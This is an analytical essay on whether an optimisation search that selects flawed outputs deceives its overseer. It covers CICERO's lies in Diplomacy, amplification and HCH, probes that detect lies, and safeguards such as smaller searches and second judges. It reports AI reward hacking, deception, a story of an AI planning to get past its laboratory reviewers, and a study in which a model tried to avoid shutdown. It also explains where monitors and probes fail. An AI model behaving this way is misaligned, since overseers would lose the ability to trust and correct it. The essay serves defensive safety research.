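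That condition doesn't exclude a best-of-n script, which always picks the highest-scoring draft in its pile but has no causal model. Ward and colleagues draw on a result that a system must have an approximate causal model of its environment if it adapts nearly optimally to changes there. A blind search doesn't need a model of the engineer, because the engineer herself scores the drafts again.

The behavioural test could still be useful on the model that writes the drafts. Ward and colleagues tried it on GPT-4. When a user said he feared he was having a heart attack, GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended chewing an aspirin. They take the change as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get him to seek help. A developer could likewise tell the model that the engineer has already approved its patch,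 and check whether it still writes the catch-all handlers.

Such a result would need careful interpretation. In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Ward and colleagues point out that the extra sentence may have alerted GPT-4 to what the text was about, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The refusal therefore doesn't establish that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, although a naive reading of the test implies that it had. Telling a model about an approval could also change its drafts for reasons unrelated to intent.

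### What evolution selects for and what people want

A search that selects for the engineer's approval won't necessarily produce something that wants her approval. In his 2018 definition of alignment, Christiano argued that it would be a mistake to equate an AI system's motives with the objective that training optimised. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people don't generally try to have as many descendants as possible, and many use contraception.

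In CoinRun, a simple video game, developers trained a program to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers later put the coin directly in front of it, the program ignored the coin and kept going to the end. Programs trained with the coin in many different places went for it wherever it was. Ward and colleagues conclude that these programs intended to get the coin and the first did not, even though training had selected both for getting it.

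This is a strong objection to reading an aim into the product of a search. The mistake would be harmless for a patch, which has no aims, but it could matter a great deal if the company were selecting a maintenance agent. Anyone who assumed that the winning agent wanted to please the engineer, when it aimed to keep reported errors low, would predict the wrong behaviour.

The objection doesn't apply to the claim that the search itself pursues high scores. People don't aim at reproductive fitness, but natural selection still favours whatever increases it. Natural selection even passes the test in *Discovering Agents*. If predators develop sharper eyesight, later generations of their prey look different because appearance affects survival.

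Few people would say that natural selection intends to hide prey from predators. If it doesn't, then adapting to consequences isn't enough for intent, and a blind search doesn't intend to fool anyone merely because its results track what the engineer fails to notice. Intent may also require foresight. A planner can avoid a bad reaction it has never provoked, whereas a blind search has to produce a draft and have it scored before the reaction can affect the search.

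### Deception without intent in animals and machines

Biologists study deception without settling what animals think. Some harmless flies have the yellow and black stripes of a wasp, so birds that have learned to avoid wasps leave them alone, and the flies don't need to know what the birds believe for this to work.

*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) adapts to AI a definition of deception from Searcy and Nowicki's book on animal communication. Under this definition, deception occurs when a receiver detects a signal and responds in a way that benefits the signaller. The response would be appropriate if the signal meant what it usually means, but in this case it doesn't. The paper calls this functional deception. Intentional deception also requires the signaller to intend the receiver to have a false belief.

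In the patch search, the signal is the thorough-looking error handler, which usually indicates careful work. The beneficiary is less obvious, because the script itself gains nothing. But in an evolutionary search, a draft benefits much as the fly does, because the search keeps it and makes variations of it. By the later rounds, nearly every draft has the handler because earlier drafts with it fooled the engineer, just as flies have stripes because the stripes fooled birds.

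The comparison fits blind best-of-n sampling less well. Any draft that has the handler has it because the model learned it from ordinary code, not because it fooled anyone. Selection explains only why the company installed one of those drafts. A model that reviewers have rewarded for such handlers is more like the fly, even if the company asks it for just one draft.

Surveys of AI deception have adopted functional definitions partly to avoid arguments about machine minds. *AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions* (Park et al., 2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. This definition doesn't require the system literally to have beliefs or goals, only a regular pattern of behaviour that results from optimizing for something other than true statements. In one example, self-replicating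 agents came to "play dead" during a test designed to remove the fastest-replicating variants.

*AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) also sets out to define deception without referring to intent. Under its formal definition, a signal is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that differs from the signaller's own, acts rationally on it, and thereby benefits or might benefit the signaller. This definition still depends on a mental state, because the signaller must have a belief. Unlike the definition that Sahbane and colleagues use, it can't be applied to a script that has none.

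Chen and colleagues' method for telling deception from accidental falsehood works better for a search. Without inferring intent, they would treat a falsehood as deceptive if it becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the signaller, recurs reliably in similar situations, and changes what the receiver believes and does.

Suppose that three drafts in every thousand contain the catch-all handler, and that a high score counts as useful to the search. The handler wins because of its effect on the engineer's judgement, and the more she overrates it, the more likely it is to win. A new search through a thousand drafts has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one handler, so the result recurs reliably. The search therefore meets all three criteria. The generator alone doesn't, because it writes handlers at the same rate whatever she thinks of them.

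The answer is different for a flaw that appears in only one draft in 100,000. A search through a thousand drafts rarely returns a draft with the flaw, so it looks like an accident when it does, while a search through a million almost always returns one. By these criteria, a company could turn an accidental falsehood into deception by generating more drafts, without changing the generator, the engineer or the script.

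That result makes more sense if the purpose is to identify false impressions that people can expect to encounter again, though it is odd if deception is supposed to reveal something about a system's character. Park and colleagues say their interest is more behavioural than philosophical, and the larger search is more dangerous for someone relying on the patch.

### CICERO

The definitions lead to different conclusions about CICERO, a program Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. Players negotiate alliances, and often break them, while competing to conquer the map. Meta trained CICERO partly on a "truthful" subset of its data, and trained it to send messages that matched its own predicted moves. Meta described the result as largely honest.

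Park and colleagues examined transcripts of CICERO's games and disagreed. In one game, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone moved there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception, and point out that a change of mind can't explain it, because CICERO made the promise after agreeing on the attack.

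Another explanation of CICERO's broken promises is that it predicted its own behaviour badly. A program that overestimates how cooperative it will be makes promises in good faith and then breaks them. Those promises may win it allies, so training it to win could favour the inaccurate forecasts. Training it to report its expected moves wouldn't correct this, because its reports would match its forecasts even when the forecasts were wrong.

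On this explanation, no part of CICERO would contain a plan to lie, so it would not be deceitful under the strict definition. Its promises would still be deceptive under a functional definition, because they would mislead other players in a way that helped it win. Selection would have acted on errors in CICERO's forecasts much as the patch search acts on errors in the drafts.

The promise to England is hard to explain this way. CICERO would have had to expect to defend the North Sea just after arranging to invade it. That could happen if the part that wrote the messages used a different forecast from the part that planned the moves, but this assumes a convenient fault in the connection between them. This explanation works better for promises that CICERO broke after circumstances had changed. Playing Austria, for instance, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement, and said afterwards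 that it had expected Russia to attack first.

Some false statements need neither explanation. When CICERO returned after a ten-minute technical failure, another player asked where it had been, and it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that this lie may have increased the player's trust. But a language model trained on human conversations might also give such an excuse because people do.

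Transcripts alone can't settle what CICERO intended. A better test would be to replay the position with England certain to leave the North Sea undefended, whatever CICERO told it. If CICERO then stopped promising protection, that would be evidence that it had made the original promise to influence England. If it made the same promise anyway, the promise would more likely have come from an inaccurate forecast or an imitated phrase.

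### The people who run the search

Intent might also come from the people who build or use a search. The company with the faulty patch wanted working software. It would have run the search just as readily if the engineer's judgement had been perfect, so it didn't intend to exploit her mistakes.

A different operator could use the same search to deceive. Suppose a contractor earns a fee for every patch the company accepts. He knows that the engineer overrates some kinds of bad code, so he generates a thousand drafts, has her score them and submits the one she scores highest. If the company were certain to pay him anyway, he wouldn't bother with the search. He is using the script to get her approval for code he has no reason to think is sound. The search itself is unchanged, so the operator's intent is a poor guide to how it works.

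Operators can also intend only part of an effect. In the political persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues intended to change people's opinions and selected replies that they predicted would do so. Nothing suggests that they intended the accompanying fall in accuracy, which they measured and reported.

A lack of intent doesn't free an operator from blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner base the degree of blame for an outcome on how much more likely the action made it than an alternative would have. They reduce the blame if the alternative would have been more burdensome for the agent. They also allow the calculation to use the probabilities the agent should have known, so a doctor who never read a drug's warnings can't escape blame by saying the drug seemed safe.

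With the same rare flaw, a search through 100,000 drafts returns a flawed patch 63 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for a search through 100. If the company should have known about the risk, its degree of blame for choosing the larger search is about 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though it sincerely wanted a sound patch. Nothing reduces the blame, because the smaller search is also cheaper to run.

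### Verdicts on each kind of search

The table applies each account to a search that has returned a faulty patch. For the two causal accounts, it treats the engineer's score as the search's goal.

| Account | Blind best-of-n | Evolutionary search | Planning with a model of the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A component has a goal and believes the output will mislead | No | No | Yes, if the planner recognises the flaw |
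| The system adapts when its effects change (Kenton and colleagues) | Yes for the whole search, if the overseer scores again; no for its parts | Yes for the whole search, even during a run | Yes, once its model of the overseer reflects the change |
| The system intentionally causes the overseer's judgement (Ward and colleagues) | No; it intends only that the winner has a high score | No; it affects later judgements but doesn't select drafts for that reason | Yes |
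| The system deceives the overseer (Sahbane and colleagues) | No | No | Yes, unless the planner believes the patch is sound |
| The output systematically misleads in a way that serves another outcome (Park and colleagues) | Yes, if fooling answers are common enough to keep winning | Yes, if the flaw spreads because it raises scores | Yes, if the planner regularly relies on the overseer's mistakes |
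| The operator intends to mislead | Depends on the operator | Depends on the operator | Depends on the operator |

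## Whether harmless parts make a harmless whole

In blind best-of-n sampling, no part of the search means to mislead the engineer. If a system is benign whenever all its parts are, then the faulty patch was only an accident, and nobody needs to worry about how the parts are combined. Iterated amplification needs some version of this principle because it builds a powerful system out of a huge number of calls to a weaker one, and people can't check the powerful system directly.

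### The argument by induction

Christiano set out the argument in March 2017. He starts with a benign human expert, whose judgements supply the reward for training a fast agent. Robust training keeps the agent benign even where it becomes incompetent. The agent is weaker than the expert, so the next step is amplification, in which the expert consults the agent thousands of times in an hour. This slow team then trains the next agent. Christiano says the main difficulty is making sure the team doesn't acquire new preferences as it becomes more capable.

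The argument rests on two claims:

- If the overseer is benign, and the training method works, the agent it trains is benign.
- If the agent is benign, and amplification works, the expert who consults many copies of it forms a benign team.

By induction, every later agent is benign too, however capable it becomes.

Christiano had not formalized either claim and wasn't sure that anyone could do so completely. The second claim is close to being true by definition. Amplification "works", in his sense, only if it makes an agent more capable while keeping it benign, so a procedure that turned benign agents into a malign team wouldn't count. The open questions are whether any procedure works and how anyone would recognise one that did.

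Christiano acknowledged that an agent may be benign only with high probability, and that the chance of failure may grow exponentially from round to round. Suppose each call has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a malign answer, each team makes 1,000 calls, and a single malign answer is enough to corrupt the result. The first team then fails on about one question in a million. If the agent it trains fails equally often, a second team that calls that agent fails on about one question in a thousand, and a third team, built the same way, fails on about 63 per cent of questions. Christiano expected to deal with this by demanding more of the amplification step.

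The argument also covers only agents that learn their behaviour as a whole from reward. It leaves out systems that plan by searching with a model of the world, and this gap matters more for a search. Christiano thought extensive planning was a likely sticking point. Cotra's account of the scheme similarly requires any search or logic the system doesn't learn to preserve alignment itself. A script that picks the highest score is an unlearned search of this kind. Even for the agents the argument covers, Christiano put the strategy's chance of eventually succeeding at perhaps as high as 50 per cent.

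### A search made of honest answers

The team can still search even if the argument leaves search out, because the expert can carry out a search by asking questions. Suppose the engineer with the crashing document service asks 100,000 copies of a benign model to write a patch each, and asks another copy to rate each patch. She then has copies compare the ratings, two at a time, until one patch remains.

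Every copy gives its honest best answer, and the copies that compare numbers are always right. But if the raters, like the engineer, can't see the subtle flaw in one draft in 100,000, the team still returns a flawed patch 63 per cent of the time.

If the engineer had asked the same questions and received the same answers, but installed one of the patches at random, the chance of a flawed patch would have been one in 100,000, the same as for a single draft. Checking each answer for signs of bad intent could never distinguish the dangerous team from the safe one, because the answers are equally honest in both and the teams differ only in how the engineer uses them.

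A large search can happen without anyone deciding to run one. Suppose everyone who receives the request asks two copies for a patch and passes on the one that looks better, and the copies do the same, down through 17 levels. The bottom level writes 131,072 drafts. Each participant compares only two patches, which seems like ordinary care. But if they all judge patches in the same way, the person at the top receives the highest-rated of all the drafts, which has the flaw 73 per cent of the time.

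Distillation can build up the same search one round at a time. A model that learns to reproduce the better of two drafts can write in one attempt what used to take two. A second model, trained on the better of two drafts from the first, matches the best of four. After ten rounds of perfect distillation, the model matches the best of 1,024 drafts and writes a flawed patch about 1 per cent of the time. After twenty rounds, it does so more than 99.9 per cent of the time. No round more than doubles the risk, so a developer who compared each model with the one before would see little cause for alarm until late in the process.

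In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano invited people to look for obstacles that might defeat his approach. In the discussion that followed, he agreed that the expert could carry out an exponentially large search within the amplification step, but wrote that the difficult problem was how to do it without introducing malign optimization.

One participant thought such a search would be too slow to matter in practice. But a team can start with a small search, train a model to predict which branches are worth exploring, and use its predictions to search further in the next round, much as AlphaGo Zero does. Banning search altogether would hurt performance. Christiano said that amplification has to do some optimization of this kind to perform as well as the reinforcement learning it is meant to replace.

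### Workers who do not understand the calculation

Yudkowsky objects to the idea that good parts guarantee a good system. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), he adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols, and the room produces sensible replies in Chinese. Searle denied that such a system understands Chinese, since the person inside doesn't, but Yudkowsky thinks it can. If the person's ignorance of Chinese need not carry over to the room, their values need not either. For example, when the room orders from a restaurant, the person can't make the order reflect their own taste.

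Yudkowsky's main example is a crowd of workers who each live for a day. They start out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. Together they have to invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses curvature without computing the full matrix of second derivatives. He can't see how they would manage it except by carrying out the steps of a program that none of them understands. Letting each worker refuse a step wouldn't help, however good the workers were, because they couldn't tell whether the calculation served a good or bad purpose.

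He also imagines a crowd so large that it carries out an evolutionary search for whatever its members most approve of. He expects the search to find ways of manipulating them. The engineer's team is a small version of this.

In replies included in the same essay, Christiano agrees that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimization, and says he never meant to argue that a system made of aligned neurons is aligned. In his view, misalignment results from specific optimization pressures. He wants to start with weak agents that do no problematic optimization, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. He thinks the underlying disagreement is about how far people can break difficult thinking into simple pieces, and he hoped to settle it by experiment.

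Ignorance alone doesn't make Yudkowsky's workers dangerous.

 

A 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be correct if it passed a proof checker that accepts only valid steps, even if nobody had read all of it. Workers who carried out Hessian-free optimization correctly would likewise find a good solution to the problem they were given. The danger comes from searching for high scores when the scores can be wrong. The engineer's team does this even though each member understands their own task.

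Yudkowsky's remarks about Go fit this explanation better than his example of the workers does. Repeated cycles of search and training can keep improving a Go program because the rules determine who has won. If the network's own evaluations of its moves were the only measure, there would be no way to tell whether further cycles were making it better or worse.

Christiano is right to focus on how the parts are combined rather than what they intend, but he doesn't specify which optimization is problematic. Choosing the better of two patches is optimization, and any useful team will do it. Repeating that choice for twenty rounds can be disastrous, and there is no obvious round at which to stop.

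Computer security has an example of harmless parts that combine badly. In return-oriented programming, an attacker adds no new code to a program but strings together short pieces of its existing code, each harmless in its original place, to make the computer do something else. A participant in the discussion of Christiano's scheme used this comparison to argue that any team able to answer general questions could probably be made to run any program. Another added that showing each member only a small part of a problem may protect that member from manipulation but make it harder for the team to notice an attack. Return-oriented programming needs an attacker to choose the pieces, but a search can select them without one.

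### Harmless habits of thought in one AI

In 2023, Nate Soares of MIRI argued that the thinking habits of a single AI can combine in the same way as separate workers. He was responding to researchers at large AI companies who seemed to him to think that training an AI not to deceive might well be enough. He illustrated the problem with a story whose details he considers unlikely.

In the story, developers have trained an AI to shut down any line of thought that leads towards deception. The AI is designing a bacterium with a diamond-like shell, and it sends instructions to a laboratory, where human operators review the long ones and sometimes discard them. The AI keeps no memory of the discarded instructions, so it sees only that longer instructions bring longer delays. It extrapolates to a more than 1 per cent chance that its next batch will lock up the laboratory for 200 years.

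The AI treats this as an engineering problem. It discovers that unfamiliar instructions also cause delays, and that the delays vary with the kinds of question the operators ask that day. Whenever it comes close to thinking about people reviewing its work, the trained block cuts off the thought. A monitoring process detects the stall and tries a method that has worked on other problems, translating the situation into an abstract graph of points and weighted links. Some of the points stand for operators, and the weights reflect how carefully each operator checks the AI's output.

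A brute-force search through the graph finds a solution in which the AI waits for a particular day of the week and sends a dozen or so small requests before the large one. In ordinary terms, this is a plan for getting past the reviewers, but the block has never had to work on graphs. Extending the block to graphs might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or route network traffic.

Soares concludes that deceptiveness isn't a simple property of individual thoughts. Looking at a problem from another angle is useful and innocent, and developers can't train it away without crippling the AI. As long as deceiving the operators would help with the task, a good enough problem-solver may find some way to discover this.

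The last step resembles a blind search, since the procedure that explores the graph operates without information about what the points stand for. But the graph contains a model of the operators, and the search picks a plan because of the plan's predicted effect on them. The AI as a whole is therefore a planner with a model of its overseer, by the causal tests of intent. The story shows how intent could be spread across parts that each lack it. It is weaker evidence about searches that have no model of the overseer anywhere.

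One commenter objected that the AI in the story applies its intelligence only to the engineering goal. The commenter argued that an AI with an equally strong desire to be honest would work just as ingeniously to find and remove hidden deception in its plans, but didn't know how to instil that desire reliably. Another suggested a check that translates every plan back into ordinary terms and examines it from several angles before the AI acts. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center asked why the AI would get around the block with an elaborate graph search rather than something more mundane. Soares agreed that the question was fair.

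The first objection is a good one against the story, because an AI that can recognise deception might also learn to care about avoiding it. It doesn't help with the patch search, because the script can't care about anything. Translating plans back doesn't help there either, because the engineer already sees the patch in its ordinary form and likes it.

### Ideas that spread inside HCH

HCH may be vulnerable to this kind of search even though it contains no selection script, only a person who consults copies of the same person. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano writes that he might expect selection among ideas in any sufficiently large group of people. HCH could be unimaginably large, and in a tree of 10¹⁰⁰ people, selection among ideas could be much stronger than the natural selection that produced human beings. Christiano also warns that a team may behave badly on some unusual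 inputs even if each of its members is protected from those inputs.

People in HCH pass questions down the tree and answers back up. Suppose an idea makes its readers likely to repeat it in their own questions, so that each reader passes it on to 1.1 others on average. After a hundred levels, each original copy has produced about 14,000. An idea that reaches only 0.9 others on average has almost vanished by then. Ideas spread because people repeat them, so those that spread may include both excellent methods and persuasive mistakes.

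An idea also has to survive imperfect copying. One commenter on HCH argues that a pattern of flashing lights that brainwashed people into passing it on would spread badly, because a slightly altered version would stop working. Ideas last longer if readers tend to repair them, for example by filling in a missing step in a familiar argument. If that is right, the mistakes most likely to take over HCH are the ones its human is already inclined to make.

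Christiano hopes that an overseer can understand everything that such a process "knows". He calls a question-answering system ascription universal if, given enough resources to match a computation, it is better informed than that computation under every reasonable way of attributing beliefs to it. His definition of "better informed" depends on what an observer would trust:

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁(X) | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

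Here E₁ gives the system's estimates, E₂ the computation's, and E the observer's. X is any bounded quantity, and Φ is any simple fact about the two sets of estimates. The equation means that the observer adopts the system's estimate, whatever simple fact they learn about the two sets. If the system's estimate of a patch's quality is 90 and the computation's is 20, the observer's estimate is 90.

Christiano acknowledges that someone who selects from many computations may find one that tricks the overseer. He answers that the overseer should then be better informed than the whole process, including the selection.

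This requirement is promising against a schemer. A computation that plans to trick the overseer presumably knows why the plan should work, so a better-informed overseer would know too. But a blind search may have no such knowledge. One of Christiano's ways to attribute beliefs to a computation is to ask which beliefs would make sense of its choices. For the original patch search, that would be the belief that the winning patch scores 95. This belief is true, and the engineer shares it. She can therefore know everything the search knows and still install a patch that leaks documents. If she also understands the selection process, she will know that the winner of a large search is often flawed, but not what the flaw is.

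### What a model learns from answers that fooled its overseer

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, considered a training process that searches for ways to betray the overseer and stores the results in a network as a kind of lookup table. The finished network would keep those results but wouldn't be searching for anything, so an investigator might find no deceptive belief to attribute to it. Hubinger concluded that the overseer has to understand the entire training process as well as the finished model.

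Distilling the patch search can teach a model to write a flaw out of mere habit, just as training on reviewers' ratings can. A model that learns to copy the winners from pools of 100,000 drafts will include the subtle flaw in a single draft 63 per cent of the time.

A habit is enough to explain the winners if they all have the same flaw. But searches on many tasks would turn up various flaws, such as reckless error handlers, reassuring comments and tests that check nothing. These may have little in common except that the engineer overrates them. A network could learn each flaw separately, or it could learn what she overrates and infer the flaws from that. The second approach would help it predict the winners on new tasks, so training might favour it. The model would then contain information about her blind spots that no part of the original search had.

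Checking that the model is a good imitation wouldn't rule this out. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky accepts that an exact imitation of a person would have only that person's properties. But an imitation that people can't distinguish from the original could have any property they can't detect. Christiano agrees that perfect imitation isn't plausible and that his scheme needs other protection.

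Experiments published in 2025 show that training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can lead it to other kinds. Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without mentioning the problem. The model then gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave people, even in conversations unrelated to code. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on a chosen set of questions. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

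In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models on about a thousand examples in which an assistant exploits a flawed method of grading small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. The models then exploited graders in new situations. They also preferred less knowledgeable graders, which goes beyond repeating a trick because such graders are easier to fool. One of the models, GPT-4.1, also gave users harmful advice and tried to avoid being shut down.

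The users' requests in those examples explained how the answers would be graded, so the models could see how each answer exploited the grader. Answers selected by a blind search come without that explanation, and a model might mistake them for ordinary answers.

How a model understands an exploit seems to matter a great deal. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reward to train a model on coding tasks that allowed cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more likely to sabotage safety research and to pretend to be aligned. When they told the model in its instructions that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

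What a model learns from the faulty patch could therefore depend on whether it recognizes the flaw. A model that shares the engineer's blind spot would see good code and pick up a bad habit. But if the model understands the flaw, it would see an assistant handing over dangerous code without mentioning the danger, as in Betley and colleagues' examples, and might learn to be that kind of assistant. That risk is then greatest when the model in training understands more than its overseer. These experiments don't show how large the risk is for a real search, because the researchers chose their bad examples deliberately. The outputs selected by a blind search would usually include plenty of sound work, which might weaken the effect.

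If a model did learn to aim for whatever the engineer overrates, an exploit that began by accident would become intentional. The engineer would then consult copies of that model in the next round of amplification, and the induction would fail because it would no longer start from a benign agent. Christiano saw a similar problem in a version of his scheme that trains a single agent and also uses it to help define its own reward. The agent could manipulate the reward, and the manipulated reward could then encourage more manipulation.

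## Which safeguards work when there is no intent to detect

If the patch search stays blind, safeguards that look for a model that means harm, or at least knows it is saying something false, have nothing to detect. Safeguards that weaken the selection or reduce the overseer's mistakes can still help, because they don't depend on whether anything meant to fool her.

### Transparency and trained machinery

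In the 2018 essay that separated benign from malign failures, Christiano argued that looking inside a model is a much better way to find malign failures than benign ones. A malign failure has to use the model's intelligence to do something bad. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a network to do better on its training examples, so a part of the network can become intelligent only by doing something on those examples. Whatever produces a competent failure later must therefore already run, harmlessly, during training. Investigators can look for it by studying what the model does on real training data, which is much easier than analysing everything the model might ever do.

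Christiano imagines aliens who simulate human evolution to breed mathematicians. In tests, the humans faithfully solve every problem, especially after generations of selection against those who don't. An alien who could look inside their heads might find that they solve problems only because they expect to die otherwise, and that they would behave very differently if they saw a way to escape.

The argument depends on where the competence comes from. In the patch search, developers trained the generator, but the script finds the engineer's mistake, and it only compares numbers. Investigators who looked inside the generator would find the same machinery writing both sound and flawed error handlers, and that machinery serves no bad purpose. Christiano limited his optimism to models trained by gradient descent, which excludes a script that picks the highest score.

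If the company trains a model on the winning patches, and the model learns to predict what the engineer overrates, the computation that makes those predictions will run throughout training, and investigators could look for it. Transparency tools may therefore reveal more about a model distilled from a search than about the search itself.

Christiano warned that repeatedly training away the failures investigators find and understand might leave only those they don't understand. The training would then be another search that accidentally fools its overseer, in this case the investigators.

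### Probes that detect lies

A probe is a small classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether a property such as dishonesty is present. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts. They looked for knowing falsehoods, meaning statements that the model believes to be false, rather than defining deception by intent.

They tested the probes on AI agents told to carry out a hidden task alongside the user's. After each action, they added a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user didn't ask for, and compared the probe's readings for "Yes" and "No". Given one step from a hidden task and one innocent step, the best probe scored the first higher 98.7 per cent of the time. The strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions did so 97.7 per cent of the time. In another test, two models denied having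 the same hidden goal, and only one was lying. The probe caught 94 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the honest denials, although the transcripts had the same structure.

A probe of this kind works only if the model believes one thing and says another. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives the example of a model that answers wrongly about an event because its training data ended too early. No one should expect a detector to flag this, since the model is simply mistaken. The model that writes the patches may also mistakenly believe, as the engineer does, that catch-all handlers are good practice. If so, even a perfect lie detector would pass all thousand drafts.

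If the generator does know that the handler shows documents to people without permission, a probe has something to detect, but somebody has to ask the right question, because most code doesn't assert anything. After each draft, the company could ask the generator whether the service can ever show a document to someone without permission, and then probe the answer. A vaguer question might not work. In one set of long transcripts, Hollinsworth and colleagues had to ask specifically about a hidden side task, because more general questions caused false alarms. But an engineer who knew to ask about the permission check could have read that code more carefully herself.

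A probe with a high average score can also miss many cases. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified claims ranked a bad case above a good one 97.9 per cent of the time. But when set to flag no more than 2 per cent of neutral turns, it caught only 56.8 per cent of the transcripts with falsification, and at 1 per cent it caught 18.9 per cent. Even if a probe could recognise flawed patches and caught 57 per cent of them, a search 2.3 times as large would cancel the benefit.

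Some probes don't track truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on examples that separate truth from other properties. In one test, the model is told to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, but the correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones. Every earlier probe failed at least one of three such tests, and many tracked obedience to instructions or how likely the response was. A probe that tracks likelihood might happen to flag a bizarre patch, but it could miss a catch-all handler, which is ordinary code. The paper's new probe passed all three tests.

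Lie detectors can also select which answers get an expensive second review. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) simulated a cheap rater who prefers an undetected lie to the truth about 73 per cent of the time. Answers that the detector flags go to a more reliable rater, who prefers the lie only 12 per cent of the time. With a detector set to catch 99 per cent of lies, the rate of undetected deception after training was 34 per cent for a model with 1 billion parameters and 14 per cent for one with 405 billion.

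If the generator doesn't know about the flaw in the patch, the detector finds no lie. That arrangement would then leave the patch with the cheap rater, who would score it highly.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that developers can often deal with non-strategic deception by measuring behaviour, since only a strategic deceiver would try to defeat the measurement. The faulty patch won't behave better when it is being tested. If a tester blocks the permission server and requests a private document, the service will hand it over every time, but someone has to think of that test first.

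### Smaller and softer searches

The simplest safeguard when there is no intent to detect is to compare fewer candidates. For the flaw that appears in one draft in 100,000, cutting the pool from 1,000 drafts to 100 makes the company about ten times less likely to install a flawed patch, while the best sound patch is only somewhat worse. Unlike most safeguards, this one also takes less compute.

The company could instead keep the large pool and choose at random among the better drafts. Suppose three of the thousand drafts contain the catch-all handler and score 95, above everything else. A script that takes the highest score will always install one of them, but a script that picks at random from the top 50 will do so only 6 per cent of the time. The drawback is that the top 50 average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, well below the best. Taylor's quantilizer bound generalises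 this protection.

Soft best-of-n favours high-scoring drafts but doesn't always select the highest. In a common form, each extra point multiplies a draft's chance of selection by a fixed factor, so the method gives less protection when the overseer badly overrates a draft. With a factor of 1.5, three flawed drafts that score 95 are together about as likely to be selected as fifty sound drafts that score 88.

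*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection on models that turn images and instructions into actions. The researchers scored 75 candidate actions for safety and for progress on the task, and tried four strengths of soft selection on 60 cases. No single strength was best on both measures for every kind of scoring error, and the researchers call the benefit of soft selection modest.

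Khalaf and colleagues propose a procedure called HedgeTune for finding the right strength. They also propose drawing the number of candidates at random from a Poisson distribution, which comes very close to the best possible trade-off between a high score and a small KL divergence when scores are evenly distributed. Such hedging takes little extra computation, but somebody has to measure true quality on a sample of answers to find where it peaks, and a small sample can miss a rare flaw.

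### A stronger overseer and a second judge

A better overseer reduces the chance that any given draft fools her. The risk that at least one draft fools her is at most that chance times the number of drafts, so halving the chance offsets doubling the number of drafts. If the number of drafts grows faster than the chance falls, this upper limit on the risk rises.

Christiano hoped that amplification would provide an overseer significantly smarter than the model. That may not be enough against a blind search. The engineer could understand code far better than the model that writes the drafts and still be fooled by one draft in 100,000. Her checking has to become more reliable as the search grows, as well as when the model improves.

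Amplification also takes a lot of compute here, since consulting 1,000 copies of a model about each of 100,000 drafts requires 100 million calls. If the copies come from the model that wrote the patches, they may share its mistakes, in which case extra copies add little.

Bringing in a second judge after the search has finished is often cheaper. The script chose the winning patch because the engineer gave it a high score, so that score is probably too high. The selection doesn't inflate the second judge's score, provided that the two judges' errors are unrelated. Researchers test models on data they kept out of training for the same reason. Since the second judge rates one patch instead of a thousand, the company can afford to have a security specialist spend a week on it.

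The protection disappears if the specialist shares the engineer's blind spot, which can easily happen when they have the same training. A judge with different expertise may be more useful than a slightly better judge with the same expertise.

This safeguard also weakens if the company keeps submitting patches until the specialist approves one. Suppose the specialist misses one flawed patch in ten, at random. If the company submits only the top-scoring patch and stops after a rejection, a flawed one gets through 10 per cent of the time. If it submits the next-highest patch after each rejection, and the top three are flawed, one of them gets through 27 per cent of the time. A search through 10,000 drafts would put about 30 flawed ones at the top, raising the figure to 96 per cent. Repeated submission then selects for flaws that the specialist misses too. The company would do better to treat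 a rejection as a sign that something is wrong with the first judge.

### Arguments too long to check

The overseer may also make fewer mistakes if she judges smaller pieces of work. A reply to Yudkowsky's thought experiment about the High-Rated Sentence Producer suggested that the ratings would stay reliable if the system could output only single steps of a mathematical proof and people rated each step alone. A proof can answer a harder question with more steps rather than harder ones.

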